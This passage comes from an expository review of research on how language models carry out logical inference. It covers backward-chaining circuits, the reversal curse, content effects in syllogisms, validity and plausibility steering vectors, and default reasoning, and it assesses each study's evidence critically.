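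This is classical semantics in a narrow domain, learned from training labels that a conventional solver produced using the classical rules. A network that followed LP would never answer "unsatisfiable", because giving every variable the value "both" makes every clause at least true. The answers alone cannot rule out intuitionistic logic because, by Glivenko's 1929 theorem, classical and intuitionistic logic agree on which of these formulas lead to a contradiction. The network's method is better evidence against intuitionistic logic, since no finite truth table captures that logic.

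Checking every assignment soon becomes impractical, because each added variable doubles the number of assignments. A model can instead write out its reasoning. Pan, Ganesh and colleagues (2024) proved in *Can Transformers Reason Logically?* that transformers can solve 3-SAT, a harder problem with three statements per clause, by writing out deductions and backtracking when an assignment fails. The models they trained on such written traces did well on new problems of the sizes seen in training, but had limited success with longer ones.

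### Chaining rules backwards

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer transformer to find paths through trees with 16 nodes. Given a tree's connections, its root and a goal, the network outputs the path from the root to the goal. If we read a connection from A to B as "if A then B", the path is a chain of modus ponens steps. The network got the whole path right for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees. It often has to look several steps ahead within one forward pass to choose even the first step.

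The network finds a route through a tree by working backwards from the goal, a method called backward chaining. A node may lead to two others, but only one node leads to it, so there is only one way back. The first layer copies the start of each connection to the position of its end. In each later layer, an attention head finds the connection that ends at the current node and copies its start to the last position. If the tree contains A → B → C → D and the goal is D, successive layers retrieve C, B and A. This differs from the fallacy of inferring A from "if A then B" and B, because the network is only searching for a route to B.

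The network has five layers after the first, so it can go back five steps. If this account is right, the head in layer 4, for example, should give the same output for any two trees with the same node three steps above the goal. When Brinkmann and colleagues swapped outputs between such trees, the network kept nearly all of its performance on paths of up to five steps. For longer paths, it also chains backwards from other nodes and joins the pieces. When that fails, it favours next nodes that are not dead ends. The analysis covers only inputs that list the connections from the bottom of the tree upwards, although the network was trained on shuffled lists.

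The task has no negation, so every logic in which modus ponens is valid fits the result equally well. The experiment shows that a transformer can apply rules repeatedly in a single pass, up to a limit set by its depth. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) studies how writing out the steps can replace additional layers. A one-layer transformer can write the path from the goal to the root and then reverse it.

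### Finding the rule and the fact

Pretrained language models have to find the relevant rule among others in a text. *A Implies B* (Hong, Dikkala and colleagues, 2024) studied this in Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-27B. In a typical problem, the rules are "P or Q implies R" and "S implies T", P and S are true, Q is false, and the model has to give the truth value of R. The letters are arbitrary, which rules out content effects, where the believability of a conclusion influences judgments of whether it follows.

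Worked examples in the prompt showed the models how to answer with a short proof that starts with the relevant fact, in this case that P is true. Hong and colleagues examined how the model chooses the first token, "P". In Gemma-2-9B, four groups of attention heads contribute:

1. Heads in layers 19–23 find the rule. From the position of "R" in the question, the main one directs over 85% of its attention to "R" in the rule.
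2. Heads in layers 20–24 move this information to the last position.
3. Heads in layers 24–26 find the fact. The main one directs about 60% of its attention to the sentence about P.
4. Heads in layers 28–30 decide on the answer. The main one directs about 80% of its attention to "P" itself.

To find out which components were necessary, the researchers changed the question from R to T, so that the correct first token changed from "P" to "S", and patched activations between the two versions. A small set of heads had large effects, while almost all the MLPs had little effect. In a more specific test, they swapped the order of the two rules, which leaves the answer unchanged, and patched only the signals that heads use to locate a rule. As expected, this affected the heads in the first group most.

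The researchers separately tested whether 13 heads from these groups were sufficient. They fixed all other heads at their values for the altered question and measured how much of the original logit difference remained. A score of 1 means that the model favours "P" as strongly as before, and −1 means that it favours "S" just as strongly.

| Heads left to run normally | Score |
|---|---|
| None | −1.00 |
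| All 13 | 0.94 |
| All except those that find the rule | −0.97 |
| All except those that move the information | −0.40 |
| All except those that find the fact | 0.17 |
| All except those that decide | −1.11 |

The 13 heads are therefore nearly sufficient for the task, and each group is needed. The MLPs ran normally throughout, so the result does not show that the heads could do the task without them.

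This is good causal evidence, but mostly about how the model finds premises. The first token only has to identify a fact that satisfies the rule. The model outputs that R is true several tokens later, when the fact and the rule are already in the proof it has written. The circuit could therefore be a sophisticated way of looking up "P", with the modus ponens step happening afterwards.

The problems also provide little evidence about how models handle false conditions. If S is false, the correct answer for T is "undetermined", and a model that answered "false" would be treating "if" as "if and only if". Some of the worked examples included a false S, but in the "or" problems used for the two smaller models, S was always true in the question the model had to answer.

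Gemma-2-27B has the same four groups, plus heads that respond to whether a rule contains "and" or "or". Three-layer transformers trained only on this task were almost perfectly accurate but mixed the steps together. They also began working out the answer earlier than the pretrained models, which did little until they reached the question. Small trained networks such as Brinkmann's may therefore be a poor guide to how language models organise the same inference.

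### Facts, expressions and queries

In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) required models to give a truth value immediately. One prompt makes A true and B false, defines C as "not-A or not-B", and ends with "C is". The right answer depends on the whole expression, so the model cannot copy it from a relevant fact. The problems cover 11 kinds of rule, and about half require an intermediate value. When the facts came first, the two Qwen3 models answered about 87% of the problems correctly, and Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B answered about 64–65% correctly. Guessing would give about 50%.

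To find out at which layers each part of the prompt matters, the researchers replaced that part's attention and MLP outputs with average values, one layer at a time. The facts mattered most in early layers, the expression in middle layers and the query in late layers. This order stayed the same when the expression came before the facts, which suggests that it doesn't simply reflect the order of the prompt.

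Patching showed that when the facts came first, the information that determined the answer moved from the words "True" and "False" to the end of the expression, and then to the end of the query. In Qwen3-14B, disabling 64 of the attention heads that attend to the facts reduced the probability of the correct answer minus that of the wrong one by 0.74, while disabling 64 heads with no identified role raised it by 0.04. The evidence from the other model families is weaker, because disabling any group of heads in Llama had much the same effect, and disabling even unrelated heads in Mistral did serious damage.

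Chen and colleagues could tell when the MLPs mattered but not what they computed, which is a large gap because some part of the network has to work out "not-A or not-B". Their analysis also includes only pairs of prompts that a model answered correctly both before and after a fact was changed. When the facts came first in the prompt, such pairs made up about 75% of the total for Qwen3 but only 35–38% for the other two models.

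The stages are evidence that models organise this computation in a regular way, but they don't help identify which logic, if any, the models follow. The candidate logics all assign the same value to each of these expressions when every variable is either true or false.

### Proofs in words and in symbols

If a network applies a rule because of its form, it should process the rule similarly in English and in logical notation. Fang, Thai and Lei (2026), in *Discovering a Shared Logical Subspace*, looked for such similarities. They gave models pairs of proofs with the same steps, one in words and one in symbols, and averaged the residual stream over each proof. They then used a statistical method called canonical correlation analysis to find the 32 directions along which the two sets of averages varied together most closely.

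Next, they increased the activity in this subspace while the model wrote out its reasoning. If P(h) is the part of the activation h that lies in the subspace, the intervention is

h becomes h + λ · |h| · P(h) / |P(h)|

where λ sets the strength. Accuracy rose by 1.6 to 11 percentage points across five models and four logic benchmarks. On the benchmark where the researchers compared directions, random ones gave no consistent gain and a negative λ caused sharp drops. Directions found with artificial proofs also improved accuracy on exam-style logic questions by 2.6 to 4.4 points, while accuracy on a test of common sense hardly changed.

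The subspace evidently affects performance on logic problems, but it may not represent logical form. Both proofs in a pair are about the same things, so activations along a direction for "Tweety" or "bird" would also vary together across the two versions. Names and concept words had the largest shares of their activation in the subspace, while negations and quantifiers such as "every" had smaller shares. A useful control would pair each verbal proof with a symbolic one that has the same names but a different logical structure.

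Some of the gains may also have come simply from keeping the model from repeating itself. In Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning that had previously led to a wrong answer became almost ten steps shorter on average with the intervention. In one case, the unmodified model repeated that it could not conclude anything, while the modified model reached the right answer and stopped. The researchers counted unfinished answers as wrong, so preventing such loops could improve accuracy without improving any single inference.

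### Whether a premise changes the truth value of its consequence

A more direct way to study inference is to change how true a premise appears inside the network and observe the effect on its consequence. *Truth-value judgment in language models* did this with school science questions. The prompt labelled a premise, such as "New York is in the northern hemisphere", as correct or incorrect, then did the same for a proposed answer.

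In Llama-2-7B, one probe trained without premises gave an average probability of 0.50 to answers shown without a premise. A supporting premise raised this to 0.78, and a premise that contradicted the answer lowered it to 0.24. But on average, unrelated premises moved this probe's output about 90% as much as relevant ones. Training the probe with premises reduced the effect of unrelated premises but did not eliminate it.

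The intervention is stronger evidence of inference. In layers 8–14 of Llama-2-13B, Schouten and colleagues moved the activations of affirmed premises along the truth direction, towards "false". The probe's probability for answers supported by the premises then fell by up to about 10 percentage points, while its probability for contradicted answers rose. The direction of the effect therefore depended on how the statements were related. If the network merely carried "falseness" from one sentence to the next, both probabilities should have fallen.

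The effect is modest, and Schouten and colleagues measured it with the probe rather than in the model's answers. The premises supported the answers in many ways, often with the help of background knowledge, so the experiment does not test modus ponens on its own. It does suggest that the model uses the truth direction to make inferences, rather than only to represent their results.

### Rules in the prompt and facts in the weights

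In all these experiments on pretrained models, the premises were in the prompt. Models handle facts learned in training differently. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*". Some facts always gave the name first, and others always gave the description first. They then tested the model with questions in both orders.

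| Order in training | Accuracy in the same order | Accuracy in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The training data included 30 paraphrases of each fact, as well as other facts in both orders, but neither helped models reverse a fact. When asked who directed the film, a model trained on sentences that put the name first gave the right name no higher probability than a random one. Berglund and colleagues found a similar asymmetry for real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent in 79% of cases, but could name the celebrity from the parent in only 33%. When a fact was in the prompt, however, models could reverse it easily.

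The way models learn explains much of this difference. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that predicting the next token in "A is B" trains a model to produce B from A but does not directly train it to produce A from B. Berglund and colleagues suggest that training adds information about B to the network's representation of A without a matching change to its representation of B. If both names are in the prompt, attention can search for B and copy A. The heads in Brinkmann's network do this when they trace a connection from its end back to its start.

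Changing how models are trained helps, as we would expect if this explanation is right. Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, found that GLM, a model that learns by filling in missing text, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and greatly improved their performance on reversals. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) overcomes the problem by adding regularising examples to the training data, even in a one-layer transformer.

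These successes need not mean that a model has learned a general rule for reversing facts. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained Gemma-3 4B to reconstruct sentences with missing parts. The model then answered 45% of reversed questions about invented celebrities correctly, compared with nearly zero after ordinary training. But accuracy fell to 0% if the part of the sentence it would later have to recall was never missing in training, so the method worked only if it gave the model practice in predicting A from B.

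Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the activations for each fact and its reverse. The two were far apart, and a linear probe could not tell from the difference between two activations whether they came from a fact and its reverse or from two unrelated facts. This suggests that the network stores a fact and its reverse separately, although the probe could have missed a nonlinear connection.

Models can also fail to apply a rule to premises they learned in training, even when they can apply it to premises in the prompt. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, found that models drew conclusions from simple syllogisms much more successfully when the premises were in the prompt than when the models had learned them through further training. The results improved when the training data included inferences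 that a model had made from its prompt.

### Why the reversal curse is not a failure of contraposition

Contraposition is the inference from "if A then B" to "if not-B then not-A". The reversal curse concerns identity statements. "Daphne Barrington is the director" means that a name and a description refer to the same person, so it can be reversed. Most conditionals cannot. "If it is a penguin, it is a bird" does not imply "if it is a bird, it is a penguin", and a network that reversed every rule it learned would constantly make this mistake.

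Contraposition, like reversal, swaps the two parts of a rule, but it also negates both, and the reversal experiments did not involve negation. A comparable test would train a model on "every dax is a wug" and ask whether something that is not a wug could be a dax. Berglund and colleagues left logical implications to future work. Their example pairs "X implies Y" with "Not X implies not Y", which does not follow from it. The contrapositive is "Not Y implies not X".

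Models that show the reversal curse can still reverse an identity stated in the prompt, so the curse does not suggest that they use a logic in which identity works in only one direction. They have trouble retrieving a relation learned as "A is B" when the prompt starts from B. Failures to contrapose a rule given in the prompt would be better evidence about a model's logic, but even these might be reasonable, because contraposition is doubtful for many ordinary conditionals.

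## Whether validity is represented apart from plausibility

In classical logic and its main rivals, whether a conclusion follows depends on the form of an argument and not on its subject. A network that implements one of these logics should therefore judge two arguments of the same form alike, even if one has a true conclusion and the other an absurd one. Researchers usually test this with syllogisms, which are arguments that relate three terms in two premises and a conclusion. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, give these examples:

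- All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. Therefore, whales walk.
- All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore, roses are flowers.

The argument about whales is valid although its conclusion is false, and the one about roses is invalid although its conclusion is true. With an argument of the same form as the one about roses, one could conclude that mice are insects because both need oxygen. A reasoner's judgments show a content effect if it tends to reject arguments like the one about whales and accept those like the one about roses.

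### Content effects in people and models

People show content effects too, as Jonathan Evans and colleagues found in 1983. They also find syllogisms hard in general. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models as Soft Reasoners* (Bertolazzi, Gatt and Bernardi, 2024) cites a review of six studies in which people were right about 45% of the time when a conclusion followed and 41% when none did. Accuracy was 90% for one form of syllogism and 1% for another.

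A content effect therefore doesn't show that a reasoner has no logic. The reasoner may use plausibility because it cannot judge validity, or it may judge both and let plausibility influence its answer. Training can remove the effect. Bertolazzi, Gatt and Bernardi trained LLaMA-3 8B on syllogisms made of invented words, and it solved syllogisms about real things almost perfectly, whether or not their conclusions were believable. Worked examples in the prompt did not produce this result.

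A model's bias toward one answer can be mistaken for an effect of plausibility. Poddar and colleagues gave 14 models 160 syllogisms and compared accuracy where validity and believability agree with accuracy where they conflict. The gap was less than 2 percentage points for the four best models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS-20B, and 46.9 points for Llama 3.2 3B. But half of the syllogisms used invented words such as "blargs", and the study grouped their conclusions with the unbelievable ones. Its totals imply that 64 of the 82 arguments in the "agree" group are invalid, compared with 20 of the 78 in the "conflict" group, so a program that always answered "incorrect" would show a gap of about 52 points. Llama 3.2 3B rejected 84% of the valid arguments, so a bias toward "incorrect" probably explains most of its gap. The small gaps of the best models are more trustworthy because those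 models got nearly everything right.

### Validity and plausibility vectors

In October 2025, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, looked for the source of content effects in ten models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They used 1,280 syllogisms and defined the content effect as the average of two differences:

- accuracy on valid arguments with plausible conclusions, minus accuracy on valid arguments with implausible ones
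- accuracy on invalid arguments with implausible conclusions, minus accuracy on invalid arguments with plausible ones

A model that always gives the same answer scores 0 on this measure, and one that judges only by plausibility scores 1.

| | Qwen2.5-32B, direct answer | Qwen2.5-32B, written-out reasoning | Qwen3-14B, direct answer | Qwen3-14B, written-out reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, plausible (% correct) | 100.0 | 98.7 | 97.3 | 98.7 |
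| Valid, implausible (% correct) | 60.9 | 93.1 | 60.9 | 97.7 |
| Invalid, plausible (% correct) | 67.5 | 86.7 | 90.8 | 97.5 |
| Invalid, implausible (% correct) | 98.0 | 100.0 | 97.1 | 100.0 |
| Content effect | 0.348 | 0.095 | 0.213 | 0.017 |

The researchers also asked the models whether single statements, such as "All evergreens are pines", were true. For both tasks, they recorded the residual stream at the last position before the answer. At each layer, they computed

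v_validity = (average activation when the model answers "valid") − (average activation when it answers "invalid")

and a plausibility vector in the same way from the answers "true" and "false". To test a vector, they added it when the model's original answer was negative and subtracted it when the answer was positive. In late layers this reversed almost every answer, and in early layers it reversed almost none.

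The two vectors were similar. In the layers where steering worked well, their cosine similarity was between 0.48 and 0.64 for the two models in the table. The validity vector's similarity to vectors for two unrelated judgments, whether a request is harmless and whether one term is broader than another, was only between −0.17 and 0.13. Adding the plausibility vector could also make a model call an invalid argument valid, and adding the validity vector could make it call a false statement true. In nine of the ten models, this kind of steering reversed more than 75% of answers in at least one layer.

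Similarity also predicted the size of the content effect. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, the content effect rose by about 0.056 for each 0.1 increase in similarity. Asking for a direct answer instead of written-out reasoning added 0.188 to the content effect.

This correlation may be partly circular, because Bertolazzi and colleagues grouped the arguments by the model's answers rather than by actual validity. If a model has a content effect, the arguments it classifies as valid have plausible conclusions more often than those it classifies as invalid. For Qwen2.5-32B's direct answers, 68% of the first group and 33% of the second would have plausible conclusions if the four kinds of argument were equally common. Subtracting one group's average from the other's then leaves some plausibility in the validity vector, even if the network represents the two properties along separate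 directions. Computing the vector separately for plausible and implausible conclusions would avoid this.

The vectors also work only in late layers, where the network is preparing its answer. "Valid" and "true" both express approval, so the shared direction may partly represent a favourable verdict of any kind. The control tasks only partly address this, because neither involves judging whether something is correct. Judging whether a sentence is grammatical would be a better control.

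Written-out reasoning greatly reduced the content effect but did not significantly change the similarity of the vectors, so that similarity alone cannot determine how large the effect is. Perhaps plausibility matters less once the text contains a worked-out answer.

Finally, the researchers tried to remove the bias. They subtracted the average activation on the plausibility task from the average on the validity task, multiplied the result by 1.5, and added it at one layer while the model judged validity. In Qwen2.5-32B, the content effect fell from 0.348 to 0.072, while accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%, so the model made about as many mistakes as before, but they depended much less on plausibility. In Qwen3-14B, the content effect fell from 0.213 to 0.043. The paper reports that accuracy rose from 86.5% to 96.7%, but the second figure may be a copying error, because it matches, to two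 decimal places, the one given for this model when it writes out its reasoning. The researchers chose the layer by these same measures, which may make the results look better than they would on new data. The vector may also work by strengthening the signal for which task the prompt sets, rather than by separating validity from plausibility.

### A separate signal in the middle layers

Results from earlier layers suggest that networks do represent validity separately from plausibility. Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026), in *Logical subspace in LLMs*, gave Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-12B short arguments that used modus ponens, modus tollens or one of the two corresponding fallacies. In one argument, the premises are that a desk is pink and that, if it is cool, it is pink, and the conclusion is that it is cool. The models had to answer "1" for valid or "2" for invalid without writing out any reasoning.

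The researchers then searched for the smallest part of the residual stream that was enough for this task. They replaced each activation h with

μ + UUᵀ(h − μ)

where μ is the average activation on unrelated text and the columns of U are a few directions at right angles to one another. This keeps only the variation along those directions. They chose the directions so that the model's answers changed as little as possible.

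Keeping only one direction in layer 21 of Gemma, whose activations have 3,840 dimensions, or two in layer 22 of Qwen, preserved the models' judgments of validity but severely impaired factual knowledge, working memory and multiplication. Removing only these directions reduced validity judgments to about chance and left the other abilities largely unaffected. The results also held for invented words and for ways of phrasing the arguments that the researchers had not used in the search for these directions.

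Kean and Boix-Adsera describe this direction as the core machinery for logic, but a single number at each position is unlikely to carry out the inference. The direction more likely stores a result computed in earlier layers, since probes could first read validity almost perfectly at around the same depth. It doesn't merely encode the choice between "1" and "2", because other tasks used the same labels.

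This is compatible with the overlap that Bertolazzi and colleagues found. In the final layers, keeping only the logic directions also preserved performance on other tasks, which Kean and Boix-Adsera attribute to a shared output channel. Validity may therefore have its own direction in the middle layers and merge with other verdicts just before the answer. However, people have no strong beliefs about whether a particular desk is cool, so the experiment does not show whether plausibility affects the verdict stored in the middle layers. Repeating the experiment with arguments like those about whales and roses would test this.

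*Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024) also supports the idea of a logical process that plausibility can disturb. It describes a circuit that suppresses the term the two premises share, such as "mammals" in the whale argument, and passes on the information needed for the conclusion. The circuit was necessary and sufficient for syllogisms written with symbols, but world knowledge interfered with it when the terms were real words.

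Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this interference in *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They trained small networks to turn the activation for a syllogism about, say, flowers into one for an abstract version such as "All X need Y", then blended the result into the model's activations. Their score multiplies accuracy by 1 minus the accuracy gap between arguments where belief and validity agree and arguments where they conflict. On English syllogisms, the average score of six models rose from 58 to 97, compared with 72 for written-out reasoning. The networks were trained only on English but also helped in nine other languages, though less in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu.

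These gains don't show that the models already represented validity in abstract form. Maraia and colleagues used the correct labels to train the added networks, which learned to produce different outputs for valid and invalid arguments. The added networks may therefore compute validity themselves and pass the result to the model. Causal abstraction has the same problem when its alignment maps are complex.

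### Form, probability and wording

Like believability, the probability of an argument's wording is unrelated to validity but can affect a model's answer. Language models learn to predict text, so they may do better on arguments with more probable wording. In *Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance*, Wang and Shi (2025) combined 24 argument forms with 1,000 pairs of everyday statements and measured the perplexity of each question, which is higher for text to which the model assigns a lower probability.

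Both logical form and perplexity predicted how much probability ten open models gave to the correct answer, but the correlation with perplexity was only −0.09. Replacing ordinary words with invented ones roughly tripled the perplexity, yet the differences between argument forms largely remained. The models were therefore sensitive to form but, unlike a consequence relation, did not treat valid forms equally. Modus ponens and modus tollens are both valid in classical logic, but Llama-3-70B gave the correct answer an average probability of 77% for modus ponens and 52% for modus tollens. People were also better at modus ponens, with 90% correct against 63% for modus tollens.

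The modus tollens questions separate classical from intuitionistic logic. A typical one says that if Jane isn't watching a show, John is reading a book, and that John isn't reading a book. The expected conclusion is that Jane is watching a show. Intuitionistic logic yields only that it is not the case that Jane isn't watching one, because the last step requires double negation elimination. The low scores could reflect an intuitionistic reading of "not" or just the difficulty of modus tollens. Wang and Shi did not include ordinary modus tollens, which ends in a negative conclusion and is valid in both logics, so their results can't separate these explanations. The stronger models usually accepted the classical conclusion, OpenAI's o1 in 78% of cases and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 92%.

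A reasoner that follows form should also give the same answer when a premise is replaced by an equivalent one. In *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) rewrote the rules in reasoning problems using three classical equivalences: turning "if A then B" into "not-A or B", adding double negations, and applying De Morgan's laws, which, for example, turn "not both A and B" into "not-A or not-B". When a problem mixed these rewrites, o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-Next-80B changed their answers in 21.1% to 37.5% of cases, about 20 percentage points more than when they were rerun on the original problems. Explaining the equivalences in the prompt made little difference.

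Some of these equivalences fail in other logics, so a model that consistently followed a non-classical logic might also change some answers. But the changes should go mainly in one direction, because the model would lose conclusions when a rewrite depends on a rule that is invalid in its logic. Between two sets of rewritten problems, o3 went from right to wrong in 12.5% of cases and from wrong to right in 10.8%. Because these changes are nearly balanced, they look more like unreliability than a non-classical logic.

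### Valid conclusions that conflict with known facts

Ignoring content is the right policy for the arguments about whales and roses, but it can lead to strange results elsewhere. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2025), in *RULEBREAKERS*, tested models on arguments such as this one:

- Anne is either in Stockholm or somewhere in Sweden.
- Anne is not in Sweden.
- Therefore, Anne is in Stockholm.

Suppose that Anne is in Stockholm or somewhere in Sweden, and that she is not in Sweden. It follows by disjunctive syllogism that she is in Stockholm, but Stockholm is in Sweden. Psychological experiments have found that people usually don't draw such conclusions when they know the relevant facts. Chan and colleagues paired 12,800 of these arguments with versions that changed the country or, in examples about categories such as musical instruments, the category. Replacing "Sweden" with "Germany" makes the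 argument above unproblematic. A model gets a pair right if it rejects the problematic argument and accepts the other, so random guessing would get 25% of pairs right.

Llama-3-8B got 61% of pairs right, Llama-3-70B 50% and Gemma-2-27B only 7%. GPT-4o did worse than the much smaller Phi-3-mini, which scored 21%. The low scores came mostly from accepting the problematic conclusions. Gemma-2-27B and GPT-4o accepted every conclusion in the unproblematic versions. The researchers had checked that the models knew where the cities were. All six open models were also less confident on average when accepting a problematic conclusion than an unproblematic one, so the conflict had some effect on them even when it did not change the answer.

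Whether accepting the conclusion is a mistake depends on what the prompt asks. The prompts asked, for example, whether the premises "entail" the conclusion. The premises do entail it in classical logic, so a perfect classical reasoner would score 0% on this benchmark.

A suppressed premise that anyone in Stockholm is in Sweden cannot explain, within classical logic, why people reject the conclusion. Classical logic is monotonic, so adding a premise cannot cancel a conclusion. Adding this one makes the premises inconsistent. If Anne is in Stockholm or Sweden, and anyone in Stockholm is in Sweden, then she must be in Sweden, which contradicts the second premise. By explosion, both "Anne is in Stockholm" and "Anne is not in Stockholm" then follow.

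A suppressed premise therefore doesn't justify rejecting the conclusion by itself. People might be using a paraconsistent logic such as LP, in which disjunctive syllogism fails. The conclusion also fails on a cautious version of Rescher and Manor's method, because one of the largest consistent subsets of the premises implies that Anne is not in Stockholm. Or people might notice the inconsistency, decide that one of the premises must be wrong, and refuse to believe the conclusion. This is compatible with classical logic, which determines what follows from premises but not whether to keep believing them. A yes-or-no answer doesn't show which of these explanations is right.

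Later models that write out long reasoning seem to follow textbook logic even more closely. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, tested four such models on 200 arguments, including some whose formal validity conflicts with everyday judgment. In one example, the premise is that 2 + 2 is not 5, and the conclusion is that if 2 + 2 is 5, there is a blue car outside. The inference is valid for the material conditional and in intuitionistic logic, but not in relevant logic, and most people would reject it. The reasoning models almost always accepted inferences of this kind. In one transcript, a Qwen3 model rewrote "if P then Q" as "not-P or Q" and applied the truth table for "or".

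That transcript is evidence that the model can apply a textbook definition in writing, not that its forward passes treat every "if" as a material conditional. Reasoning training matters too. Models without it, when asked to reason step by step, often came closer to everyday judgments than reasoning models built on the same base model. Ozeki and colleagues found that instructions to use common sense moved all the models' answers towards everyday judgments, but that the two gpt-oss models' answers still matched formal logic about as often as everyday judgment. All four reasoning models have open weights, and neither this study nor the syllogism experiments included the leading models of late 2026.

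## Conditionals and defaults that new premises can cancel

In classical logic, a new premise never cancels a conclusion. Everyday reasoning is different, and three patterns of inference show how:

- **Antecedent strengthening** adds a condition to a conditional. "If I strike this match, it will light" does not support "if I soak this match and strike it, it will light".
- **Contraposition** would turn "if it's raining, it's not raining hard" into "if it's raining hard, it's not raining".
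- **Defeasible modus ponens** applies a rule that has exceptions. From "dogs have tails" and "David is a dog", people conclude that David has a tail, until they hear that he lost it in an accident.

Antecedent strengthening and contraposition are valid for the material conditional, but people reject these examples. Strengthening is valid because "if A then C" amounts to "not-A or C", which entails "not-A or not-B or C", and this amounts to "if A and B then C". Both patterns are also valid in intuitionistic logic, LP and Belnap–Dunn logic, so a reasoner who rejects them is not using the standard conditional of any of these systems.

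Rejecting antecedent strengthening does not make a reasoner's consequence relation nonmonotonic, because antecedent strengthening adds a condition inside a statement, whereas monotonicity concerns adding a premise to an argument. Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang (2024), in *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, describe the most popular alternative to the material conditional, on which "if A then C" means that C is true in all the relevant possible situations where A is true. The relevant situations for "if I strike this match, it will light" may include only ones where the match is dry, while those for "if I soak this match and strike it, it will light" include ones where it is wet. The first conditional can therefore be true and the second false, even in a monotonic logic.

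"Dogs have tails" is a generic, a generalisation about a kind without a word such as "all" or "most". Generics can be true despite exceptions, and their truth does not depend on whether most members of the kind fit them. "Ticks carry Lyme disease" is true although few ticks do, and "Canadians are right-handed" sounds false although most Canadians are.

### Whether models keep believing that birds fly

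Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova tested seven medium-sized open models in *Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?* (2024). Each conversation began with the model agreeing to a generic such as "birds fly". The researchers then added one sentence and asked about the generic again. They used about 650 everyday generics, and abstract ones such as "birds have property P".

All seven models agreed with generics such as "birds fly" significantly less often after an exception such as "penguins don't fly", and four never agreed with an abstract generic after an exception. Leidinger and colleagues describe this as nonmonotonic reasoning like that of humans. But they also say that people keep believing birds fly when they hear about penguins, while a classical reasoner would give up the generic. The result therefore fits a classical reading of "birds fly" as "all birds fly" better than it fits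 their conclusion.

Agreement also fell significantly after supporting examples such as "owls fly", to below 10% for Mixtral on the abstract generics. After irrelevant sentences such as "lions have manes", it fell below 20% for five models on the same set. Only OpenHermes stayed above 85% on both sets when the added sentence was irrelevant. The fact that owls fly is no reason to doubt that birds fly in either classical or nonmonotonic logic. The models may have treated the repeated question as a sign that their first answer was wrong.

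### Twenty patterns of default reasoning

Larger models did much better a year later. In *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, James Kirkpatrick and Rachel Sterken asked 28 models whether they could "defeasibly infer" a conclusion from generics and facts. Their 20 patterns include these:

- Quakers are pacifists, Republicans are not, and Nixon is both. Nothing follows about whether Nixon is a pacifist.
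- Dogs are hairy and have four legs, and Fido is a three-legged dog. Fido is still hairy.
- Birds fly, so white birds fly.

The inference about white birds has the same form as the one about the soaked match. The bird inference is reasonable because colour does not affect flight, whereas water does affect whether a match lights. Strengthening is therefore a default too, acceptable unless the added condition affects the conclusion.

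On the 15 patterns that Kirkpatrick and Sterken consider uncontroversial, Claude 3 Opus scored 96.5%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 96.0% and one version of GPT-4 93.5%. Seven of the 28 models scored near chance (50%), and three scored far below it. These scores measure agreement with expert judgments, not with one particular logic. For example, given that adults have driving licences and Mary has none, models are expected to answer "yes" when asked whether Mary is not an adult. Reiter's default logic does not support that step, so a model that followed this logic exactly would lose marks.

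Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy by an average of 11.1 percentage points among the models that had scored above 75%. Three older models (Yi Chat 34B and two versions of Llama 2) account for more than half of the loss, and without them the average is 5.6 points. Some of the errors reflect how a model interpreted the question rather than a failure to draw the inference. Gemini 1.5 Flash was given the premises that hummingbirds drink nectar, that Frank is an exception, and that Henry is a quick hummingbird. It wrote that Henry probably drinks nectar, but answered "no" because a defeasible inference could be false.

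Kirkpatrick and Sterken also asked whether the conclusions followed *deductively*. For defeasible modus ponens, the correct answer is "no" when the premise is "cats are cute" and "yes" when it is "all cats are cute". The models averaged 25% correct on the first kind and 75% on the second, so they said "yes" about equally often to both. They may have read generics as universal statements, ignored the word "deductively", or tended to say "yes" regardless of the question.

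### Withdrawing a conclusion during a conversation

In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) tested retraction more directly. Their program generates conversations that state default rules about invented things and then add facts one at a time. After each fact, the model outputs whether a conclusion holds and, in the default-reasoning conversations, whether the fact strengthened the conclusion, weakened it or had no effect.

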